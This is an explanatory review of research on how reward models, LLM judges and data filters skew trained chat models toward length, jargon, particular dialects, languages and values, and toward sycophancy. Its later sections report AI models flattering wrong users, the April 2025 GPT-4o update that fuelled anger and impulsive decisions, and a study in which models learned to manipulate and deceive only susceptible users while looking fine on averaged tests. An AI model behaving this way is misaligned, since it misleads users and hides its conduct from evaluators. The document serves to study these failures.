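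In the training data, the response with jargon was preferred in 54.4% of mixed pairs, only slightly more than half. But the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the jargon test pairs, and about as often on the vagueness pairs. Across all five features, the amount of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The test covers only single questions in English, but it suggests that reward models can turn a slight pattern in their training data into a strong preference that people don't share.

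LLM judges also differed from people, most of all on length and vagueness. That makes the WildBench scores harder to interpret. The model with the longest answers scored best, but some of its lead may come from the judge's bias toward long answers.

### Fewer kinds of answer

According to the theorem, repeated picking removes low-scoring responses but leaves the variety among the best ones alone. Raters could still reduce that variety through typicality bias, a preference for text that sounds familiar. The standard formula for the model that RLHF produces shows how this would work:

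π(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

π_SFT(y) is the probability that the SFT model gives to response y, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters add a bonus of α × ln π_SFT(y) to the reward, so that a more predictable response scores higher. Among equally good responses, the formula then simplifies to:

π(y) ∝ π_SFT(y)^(1 + α/β)

For example, a user asks for a name for a basil plant, and the SFT model suggests one of four equally good names, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives about 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. The least common name becomes a third as likely, although no rater thought it was worse. A weaker penalty strengthens the effect, because β is in the denominator.

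Bias toward familiar phrasing is hard to measure in real raters because familiar phrasing is often also clear. A fair test would need answers of equal quality that differ in how predictable they are. Loss of variety is harder to measure in chat than in pictures, which a classifier can sort into categories such as planes and cats. For chat, a developer can get a rough measure by asking the model the same open question a hundred times before and after training and counting the distinct answers.

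### Counterfactual pairs and edited reward models

Under the formula, a trait stops growing when it wins half of its mixed pairs. A developer can also stop its growth with a quota. If 10% of the pool opens with "Great question!", the developer keeps 100 such responses per 1,000 selected, instead of 118. However, quotas work only for traits that somebody has thought to count.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward model instead. They took preference pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and trained the reward model to keep scoring the chosen one higher. This cut the model's disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, but only 3.4 points for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, and rose slightly for flattery. The average over all five features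 fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the model scored essentially as well as before on a general test of reward models.

The increase for lists was predictable. In all the new pairs, the response with the list loses, which trains the reward model to penalize lists even though people like many of them. A developer could add pairs in which the list should win, such as step-by-step instructions for repotting a plant, and use counterfactual pairs only for features that people dislike.

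Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, avoid retraining the reward model. Its last layer computes the score as w·h + b, where h is a list of numbers representing the response and w is a list of weights. They estimate the direction C in which h changes as a feature such as length increases, and remove part of the weight in that direction:

w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

With w = (2, 1), C = (1, 0) and λ = 0.5, the new weights are (1, 1). The score now depends half as much on the first number as before, and its dependence on the second is unchanged. The method ranks the features by their influence on the scores in a new dataset, then combines edits for several of them.

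On pairs in which style and people's preference conflicted, the average accuracy of five reward models rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. That is a large improvement, but it only brings them up to the level of guessing. The results from training chat models are more encouraging:

| Qwen3-4B model | Words per answer | Unnecessary verbosity | Quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 274 | 0.53 | 4.24 |
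| Original reward model | 331 | 0.74 | 4.29 |
| Edited reward model | 285 | 0.58 | 4.53 |

A small Llama model trained with the edited reward model was also less wordy than one trained with the original, and its quality was almost the same. Claude Sonnet 5 gave all the quality and verbosity ratings, so these results depend on one LLM judge.

### When a length penalty shifts the problem

A more direct way to shorten answers is to subtract points for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did this while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning. They did four training runs with each penalty, which was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens.

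| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. With the penalty, the model's stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right.

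Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Reward models tend to favour confident text, and phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" add tokens, so a model penalised for length can raise its reward in two ways by dropping them. This fits the small rise in confidence, but some of the large loss of accuracy may have a simpler cause, such as the model leaving out reasoning it needed to reach the answer. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success.

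They also retested a published correction that adjusts scores for length after the fact. When all the prompts in one test were pooled, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of these the new bias was stronger than the old one. The correlation among answers to the same prompt is the one that affects training, because rejection sampling and RLHF compare answers to the same prompt.

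Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows each response's true quality. In the proof, the same corrected reward model leads to good or bad results depending on which chat model it trains, while its test scores stay the same. They recommend using a corrected reward model to train two chat models of different origins, or at least to pick from their responses, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 earlier studies they reviewed reports enough to rule out a shifted bias. Liu and colleagues' main results cover wordiness and sycophancy in two chat models they trained, but not confidence or factual accuracy.

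### Choosing the reference data

Developers who use reference data don't need to identify every bias in the reward model, because the data pulls all traits back toward their original levels. It also limits the improvements that selection was meant to bring. In the formula, a 50% share of reference data keeps a useful habit, such as checking the soil before advising on watering, as rare as an annoying one with the same win rate.

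A developer can reduce this cost by choosing reference data that contains more of what selection tends to remove. Wei and colleagues tried to keep each of four image classes above 8% of the output while simulated users favoured planes. All four ended below 8% when reference data made up half of each round and was spread evenly over all ten classes. A mixture designed to protect the four classes kept them all above 8%, although reference data made up only a third of each round. The designed mixture cost slightly more overall because the researchers had assigned higher prices to the protected classes.

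For a chat model, a similar mixture might include extra short answers, plain paragraphs and unusual but correct phrasing. The source of this text matters too. Wei and colleagues cite research showing that AI assistance makes people's creative work more alike, and that people who write with a language model adopt a different tone and vocabulary. Recent human writing may therefore already contain the habits that a developer wants to dilute. If "Great question!" opens 30% of the reference data instead of 10%, its share will settle at about 34% even with a half-and-half mixture.

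## Which dialects, languages and values selection favours

People differ in how they write and what they want from an answer, so a score that favours one style can also favour one group of people. A user may write in a regional dialect or in Hindi, or want advice that respects religious tradition. If a judge or reward model gives lower scores to conversations with any of these traits, selection removes a larger share of that group's conversations than of other people's, even though nobody meant to filter by group.

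### How a cutoff magnifies a small bias

Suppose two groups of users have equally good conversations, but an LLM judge scores the second group's 0.3 standard deviations lower on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Few people would notice this gap by reading the conversations. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation from the second group still outscores a random one from the first 42% of the time.

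Now the developer applies one cutoff to everybody. If the cutoff is t standard deviations above the first group's average, it is t + 0.3 above the second group's, and the normal distribution gives the share of each group that passes:

| Kept from the first group | Kept from the second group | Second group's keep rate relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 93% |
| 50% | 38% | 76% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 57% |
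| 1% | 0.4% | 43% |

The judge's bias is the same in every row, but its effect grows as the cutoff gets stricter. If the second group supplied 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, the 10% cutoff would keep 900 from the first group and 57 from the second, reducing the second group's share from 10% to 6%.

Keeping the highest-scoring of four responses to each prompt avoids this problem when the bias comes from the user's message, because the bias affects all four scores equally and every prompt keeps one response. Adding a minimum score brings the problem back.

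### The same answer in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, measured such a bias between languages. They used prompts and responses that professionals had translated from English into 22 other languages, so the content was the same in each. They then applied a single cutoff that about half of all responses would pass. Under some reward models, the pass rate differed between languages by more than 40 percentage points.

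The bias favoured languages with less text on the web. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, and English, French and Italian some of the lowest. On safety questions, one reward model accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One user asked why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse of two responses treated that premise as true. That response scored −4.51 in English and failed the cutoff, but its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

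Developers usually check a reward model by counting how often it scores the better of two responses higher, and these models often did so more than 90% of the time. That check can't reveal the bias, because adding three points to every Ukrainian response changes which ones pass a cutoff but not which of two Ukrainian responses scores higher.

Reward models gave higher scores in languages whose text they predicted less accurately, but this explained only part of the difference between languages. Shifting each language's scores by a fixed amount reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 61% on average. Some of the gap remained because scores also varied more within some languages than within others. The correction requires the developer to know which language each prompt is in, and a standard detector labelled 44% of prompts that mixed English and Hindi as English.

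In a real pool, the Hindi responses may be worse than the English ones, which would offset some of the effect of lenient scoring. But a high keep rate for Hindi wouldn't prove that the filter works well for Hindi speakers, because lenient scoring also lets more bad answers through.

### African American Language in reward models

Most of the research on dialect concerns African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It has its own grammar, which allows sentences such as "He at home." Researchers compare it with White Mainstream English (WME), often called Standard American English.

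In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on matched texts in both varieties. They started from RewardBench, a set of prompts each paired with a better and a worse response, and removed the programming examples, which left 1,843. A program then rewrote the prompts and responses in AAL, using ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. In earlier validation studies, AAL speakers accepted the output of each grammar rule at least 91% of the time. They rated the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but 3.01 for naturalness.

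All 17 reward models picked the better response less often in African American Language (AAL) than in White Mainstream English (WME). The average drop was 4 percentage points, and it was statistically significant for 12 of the models. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in WME, one model scored a refusal above a response that gave out a PIN, but it reversed that order when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

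The models also scored the WME version of a response above the AAL version, even when the prompt was in AAL. Training on these scores would push a chat model to answer AAL prompts in WME. Many users may not mind. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL less desirable than one that used standard English. But users of either variety are worse off if a reward model fails to score good answers above bad ones.

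The preference for WME was much less clear in text written by people. In 2,365 pairs, most of them tweets with WME translations, six reward models favoured WME, nine favoured AAL and two had no significant preference. The awkwardness of the rule-based texts may therefore explain part of the main result.

The tweets are a flawed test too, since they have no prompts. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) also found that the crowd workers who translated the tweets made them more formal and often removed swear words. That should have favoured the WME versions, so it doesn't explain why nine models preferred the AAL ones.

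*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) reports a test closer to filtering users' conversations. The test changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer identical. Eight of ten newer reward models gave significantly different scores to the two versions, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. Overall, questions about algorithms scored higher in WME, while questions about logic and planning scored higher in AAL. A developer therefore can't assume that every reward model penalises AAL, or correct the scores by adding a fixed bonus for AAL.

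### Separating selection from pretraining

Several audits have found that finished models work less well for dialect speakers. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that three models had answered correctly in Standard American English and reworded them. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the models then got 5% to 11% of them wrong in Chicano English and 6% to 13% wrong in Appalachian English. These figures probably overstate the effect of dialect, because the models had answered every question correctly before the rewording, so any rewording that changed a few answers at random would have lowered their accuracy.

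Harvey and colleagues found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, gave lower-quality answers to prompts in less prestigious English dialects, and that typos widened the gap. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026), a study of Arabic, cites research in which models also associated Bavarian and other German dialects with negative adjectives.

Haq and Saldías (2026) found a more mixed result in *Dialect vs Demographics*. Two open models refused fewer requests when the instruction was in AAL or Singaporean English. Their answers were slightly closer to a reference text, but more negative on sensitive subjects. The study used only one instruction per dialect, so the results may depend on its wording.

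We can't tell from these audits whether selection caused the differences, because the models had already been pretrained. There is good evidence that a gap exists after pretraining. Yang found that nine base models had an average loss per token about 0.56 higher on AAL than on matching WME text, which makes perplexity about 1.75 times as high. Selection could then widen the gap, because a filter that removes high-perplexity conversations as garbled would remove a larger share of those in AAL.

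Developers also filter pretraining text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language (AAL) than White Mainstream English. They estimated that AAL made up 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered collection and 0.0009% in one that kept only educational text. But those collections also differ in their sources, and the estimates depend on an unreliable classifier. Human annotators found AAL features in only 23% of the texts it labelled AAL, even when its confidence was at least 90%.

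Reward models can also inherit biases from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes reward models built on different base models but trained on the same amount of preference data from the same source. Their values still differed in ways that matched the base models, so a biased reward model does not prove that the raters were biased.

### What changes during chat training

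*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models before and after each stage of chat training. In one test, the models read a conversation from a guessing game and had to name the secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian English and 15 for Indian English. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17. Preference training had a much smaller effect.

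This gap may have existed before SFT. The base models got only 5% to 8% of the answers right in any dialect, so they may already have understood American speakers better but been unable to do the task. SFT could then have revealed the difference by teaching them the task.

The results for other languages depended on the SFT data. About 13% of the examples for Tülu 2 weren't in English, although its developers had meant to build an English assistant. Most of the non-English examples came from ShareGPT. In six of nine languages, SFT made the model better at finding answers in a passage. Zephyr, whose SFT data was 99.9% English, got significantly worse in six of the nine. Both models got worse in Bengali, which had 71 examples in Tülu's data and none in Zephyr's.

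This is the closest published evidence comes to connecting a language filter with what speakers of a language get from the trained model. An English-only filter like those used on WildChat would have removed the examples that seem to have helped Tülu. But Tülu and Zephyr also differ in base model and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

### Countries and opinions

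Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Chat training increased every model's agreement with Americans relative to its agreement with people in China, Jordan and Nigeria. Before chat training, every model was closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, and afterwards this reversed. The shifts were modest. Llama 2, for example, went from agreeing 2.5 points more with Nigerians to agreeing 3.5 points more with Americans.

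A reward model's preferences don't always carry over to the chat model trained with it. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model behind a chat model called Starling on 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. The reward model's ranking of countries closely matched Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93, but Starling's ranking stayed close to its base model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts contained few questions of this kind, so the reward model's ranking had no chance to influence Starling.

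The choice of raters can change a model when the prompts cover the subject. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then trained seven models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

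Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points better than those trained on conservatives'. The difference was 4.7 points between White and Black raters and 3.4 between women and men. The choice of raters therefore mattered, but "better" depends on how one measures toxicity and emotional awareness, which the groups disagreed about.

Ali and colleagues also report that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity 53% more than training on majority votes. They attribute this to preserving disagreement among raters, but the amount of data may have contributed. The 1,761 responses had 5,475 individual ratings, so majority voting left less than a third as many training examples.

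### When every candidate says much the same

Recruiting varied raters helps little if they all choose between similar responses. Suppose a user says that a dying basil plant belonged to their late mother. Some people would want comfort that draws on religious faith, and others would find it intrusive. If all the candidate responses are secular, the ratings can't show this difference.

PRISM was an early attempt to collect more varied preferences. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 1,500 participants, including samples that match the UK and US censuses, who had 8,011 conversations with language models and scored the responses. Each score is linked to the participant's profile. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to test fine-tuning for individual users, participants came from 75 countries and first wrote a short description of how they wanted an AI to behave. But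 only 1% of PRISM's comparisons are in languages other than English.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found a further limitation in the responses themselves. They surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, participants chose one of four responses, an ordinary one from Llama and three that the researchers had picked to express different values. These values ranged from traditional to secular, and from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression.

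People in every country were spread across both scales. In English, 21 language models gave almost exclusively secular and self-expressive responses, which covered only 41% of people's preferences. The main analysis leaves out cases where a participant chose the ordinary response, so it may overstate how dissatisfied people are with current models.

Developers usually draw responses from a model at random. Sets of four drawn this way included a traditional response only 15% of the time and one favouring survival values only 30% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values," the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

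They then tested whether the change helps a model learn a rater's values. They had GPT-4o act as a rater who always chose the response closest to one value, then trained Llama models on its choices for PRISM's prompts. With ordinary candidates, even PRISM's original responses from 21 models, the trained models expressed the chosen value barely more often than before. With the varied candidates, they beat the original models at expressing it about 70% to 90% of the time. Real raters are less single-minded, so the gains from their choices would probably be smaller.

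The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of them aren't in English. The first set of candidate responses in each conversation has three deliberately varied responses and one ordinary one. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how opinions divide on a single question. Raters explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. They earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

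### Whose preferences should count

One option is to recruit raters who represent the people the model will serve, because a few dozen contractors have no special claim to decide how it talks to everyone else. Ryan and colleagues note that the raters behind InstructGPT were mostly English speakers from the US and Southeast Asia. But a representative sample doesn't guarantee a representative model. Suppose 90% of raters prefer response X to response Y. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap between them is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the SFT model gave both responses equally often, the standard formula for RLHF makes the odds of X over Y e^(2.2/β) to 1, where a smaller β means a weaker penalty for departing from the SFT model. When β is below 1, the trained model therefore gives X more than 90% of the time.

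| β | Share of X | Share of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% | About one in 3.5 billion |

So with a weak penalty, the minority's preferred answer practically disappears even though the sample was perfectly fair.

Separate models or separate weights for each group would prevent the majority from deciding everything. This makes most sense for matters of taste, such as answer length, where giving one person a longer answer doesn't affect anyone else. But people within a group also disagree. Within each of Ali and colleagues' six groups, agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, so a model for conservatives would suit many conservatives badly.

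The system must also know or guess who the user is, which can backfire. In Haq and Saldías's tests, the models refused more requests when the user was described as Black. When one model combines answers from the perspectives of several groups, someone must also decide how much weight each group gets. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) tests weighted, equal and inverse-weighted versions of this method, but no technical result can settle which of these is fair.

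The third option is to use one expert standard for everybody. Wet soil is bad for basil whether the owner speaks AAL or Hindi, and a correct answer shouldn't lose points because of the dialect of the conversation. Experts help less with questions about values. Deas and colleagues hired three AAL speakers who had studied linguistics. They agreed fairly well on whether a native speaker had written a text, with a kappa of 0.62. They agreed much less on whether a language model should produce such a text, with a kappa of 0.19, and no better than chance on whether the text reinforced stereotypes.

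A developer who followed Coyne's advice to split the judgment into parts could combine all three methods. Experts would check facts, representative raters would judge varied responses on questions of value, and individual users would set length and tone. People would still disagree about which questions are factual, but the split limits the damage any one method can do.

### Checking a filter by group

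The studies above provide little direct evidence that filtering conversations makes a trained model serve some groups less well. Ali and colleagues changed the raters, Zhang and colleagues changed the candidate responses, and Ryan and colleagues compared models that other teams had released. None of them trained the same model with and without a conversation filter and compared how well each version served different groups.

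A developer can run that test. The first step is to record how many of each group's conversations survive every filter, as in this invented example:

| Stage | WME conversations | Keep rate | AAL conversations | Keep rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 9,000 | | 1,000 | |
| Remove duplicates | 8,820 | 98% | 980 | 98% |
| Keep only English | 8,732 | 99% | 882 | 90% |
| Apply the judge's cutoff | 4,366 | 50% | 335 | 38% |

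Overall, the selection keeps 49% of the WME conversations and 34% of the AAL ones. The language filter appears to mistake some AAL for another language, and the judge's cutoff then removes far more. Because automatic classifiers make so many mistakes, people who speak the dialect should label at least a sample of the conversations. The sample also has to be large enough, since with only 50 AAL conversations, chance alone could easily move the final keep rate by seven points in either direction.

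Keep rates can differ without bias if one group's conversations include more broken-off chats. To test for bias, the developer can ask dialect speakers to rewrite a few hundred user messages from White Mainstream English into African American Language, changing nothing else, and run the judge again. If the scores fall, the judge is reacting to the dialect.

The last step is to train two models from the same starting point. The first is trained on the filtered conversations, in which AAL's share has fallen from 10% to 7%. The second is trained on the same number of conversations, with AAL's share restored to 10% by adding back the best AAL conversations the filter removed. The developer should repeat both runs a few times, then test the models on matched questions in each dialect, measuring accuracy and refusals and asking speakers of each dialect to rate the answers. If the gap between dialects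 is smaller in the second model, the filter was contributing to the gap. If the gap is the same in both, the cause may lie in pretraining, or the pool may contain too little AAL for a different cutoff to help.

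## Whether selection makes models sycophantic

Sycophancy here means agreeing with or flattering users who need correction. It is usually explained by raters' preferences. Suppose a user with an overwatered basil plant asks, "Yellow leaves mean it's thirsty, right?" One response agrees, and another explains that the soil is still soaked. If raters prefer the response that agrees, a model trained on their choices should learn to agree with users who are wrong. Three studies from 2026 suggest that developers' choices of data, rubrics and models also matter.

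### The usual explanation

The best-known argument that selection makes models sycophantic comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. They found that five AI assistants often adopted users' mistaken views, then looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowd workers. They labelled the responses for a list of features and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the features that predicted the workers' choices. When they optimised Claude 2's responses more strongly to score well on a model of human preferences, some kinds of sycophancy became more common.

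Newer evidence suggests that people dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy being flattered. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

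About 400 people then discussed policy questions or got feedback on emails, each with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. A developer who selected on such ratings would avoid the accurate version but have no clear reason to choose a sycophantic version over the ordinary one. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest preference for flattery. Their participants also never saw two versions side by side, as raters do when they make preference pairs.

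### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its article *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

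The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of models trained with and without the new reward.

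The release process also relied on the approval of users much like those whose ratings had helped to train the model. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests did not include one for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

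Training on users' ratings can also teach a model to manipulate only a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative or deceptive answers. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A model that manipulated all of those users and nobody else would have a manipulation rate of only 2% in a test that averages over all users. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations with an LLM judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Simulated users are easier to classify than real ones, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

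### What raters choose when the user is wrong

Sharma and colleagues' finding leaves open whether raters reward agreement that they shouldn't. People will naturally prefer a response that agrees with them when they are right. To separate the two cases, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human comparisons at Meta:

- HH-RLHF, in which crowd workers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves.
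- Chatbot Arena, in which visitors to a website vote on two chatbots' answers to their own prompts.
- Community Alignment, the five-country dataset with deliberately varied responses.

An LLM judge labelled the users' claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then scored each response's agreeableness from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (an explicit endorsement). The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points. The last row instead counts responses the judge flagged for agreeing inappropriately.

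| Pairs | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs with a claim | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| All pairs, inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

In all three datasets, raters preferred responses that agreed with users who were right. The datasets differed most on invalid claims about morality and other people, such as a one-sided account of a quarrel. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured responses that backed the user, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured responses that didn't. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was also larger when a mistake could do a lot of harm (16.3 points) than when it would do little (7.8 points). But when users had made an invalid claim and seemed open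 to criticism, the less agreeable response won slightly more often.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and mostly appropriate, which may be too reassuring. The gaps in the last row are small because the judge flagged both responses or neither in more than 80% of pairs. A model learns the preference from the remaining pairs, where the inappropriate response won 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Under the earlier formula for repeated picking, a trait that wins 58% of mixed pairs grows from 10% of responses to 33% in ten rounds. These win rates don't account for other differences between the responses, such as length, so agreement may not be the reason the responses won.

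The differences between datasets may come from the raters' roles. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own claims, and one answer may take their side in a quarrel they have just described. Researchers recruited Community Alignment's raters for a study of differences in values, which may have encouraged more detached judgement. But the datasets also cover different topics and contain responses from different models, and nobody has yet had both kinds of rater judge the same pairs.

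The measurements also depend on the judge. Its verdicts matched human annotators' on about 92% of test examples, but it flagged 42% of responses in the preference data for inappropriate agreement, while another model flagged 31%. The overall gaps stayed positive with all three judges the Meta team tried.

### Rubrics that reward agreement

Developers now leave many comparisons to LLM judges, so the wording of a rubric can matter as much as a rater's taste. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took a catalogue of about 3,600 values that AI models express in conversations and chose 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony.

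Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising it and one emphasising its opposite. The instructions to Claude didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics clearly reward it. Under the social harmony rubric, the judge should favour responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Under the supportiveness rubric, it should mark down responses that challenge the user's position.

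The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning under each rubric:

| Judge's rubric | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Emphasises the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasises the opposite | 36.93% |

For all 20 values, the model trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than the one trained to show its opposite. The average difference was 2.95 points, and supportiveness had the largest, at almost 6. About a third of the average came from the opposite rubrics lowering the rate, so emphasising a value added only 2 points compared with a neutral rubric. However, the difference was still growing, from 0.3 points after ten steps to 1.1 after 250 and 1.7 after 500.

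The result doesn't measure how much sycophancy ordinary rubrics cause. When the team repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. So the danger seems to come from particular wording, which a developer can find by reading the rubric or testing it on conversations where the user is wrong.

The Meta team also found a source of sycophancy unrelated to selecting training data. When they put a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 points on average across 14 models. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Without a profile, the rate ranged from 0.2% for Claude 4.6 Opus to about 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Something in how companies build their models must therefore matter a great deal, though the experiment can't show what.

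### Sycophancy before preference training

If raters' preferences were the main cause, sycophancy should appear mostly during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this by running three tests on three open models whose developers had released a version from each training stage. The first test measures how often the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when a user disputes its answer to a maths or medical question. The second measures how often the model takes the user's side on a matter of opinion, where 50% is neutral. The third measures how often the model validates users who ask for advice, avoids giving them direct guidance or accepts their assumptions.

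| Test | Model | Pretraining | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
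| Social sycophancy in advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the model's sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. The jump at SFT is clearest in the advice test. After SFT, the three models emotionally validated the user in 65% to 84% of their answers to open-ended questions, compared with 19% for people who answered the same questions.

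The 92% figure understates how much preference training mattered on some tests. On matters of opinion, a model that ignored the user's view would score about 50%. Tülu 3's SFT version was already 83% as far above that level as the later version, while Olmo 3's SFT version was only 68% as far above it as the final model. Most of Olmo 3's increase on that test came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

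Averages also hide some changes. Part of the advice test uses Reddit posts where other users judged the poster to be in the wrong. On these, preference training made Olmo 3 validate the poster more often (88%, up from 74%) but accept the poster's account less often (71%, down from 88%).

Yang and colleagues then looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, and measured how strongly training examples activated it. SFT and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets.

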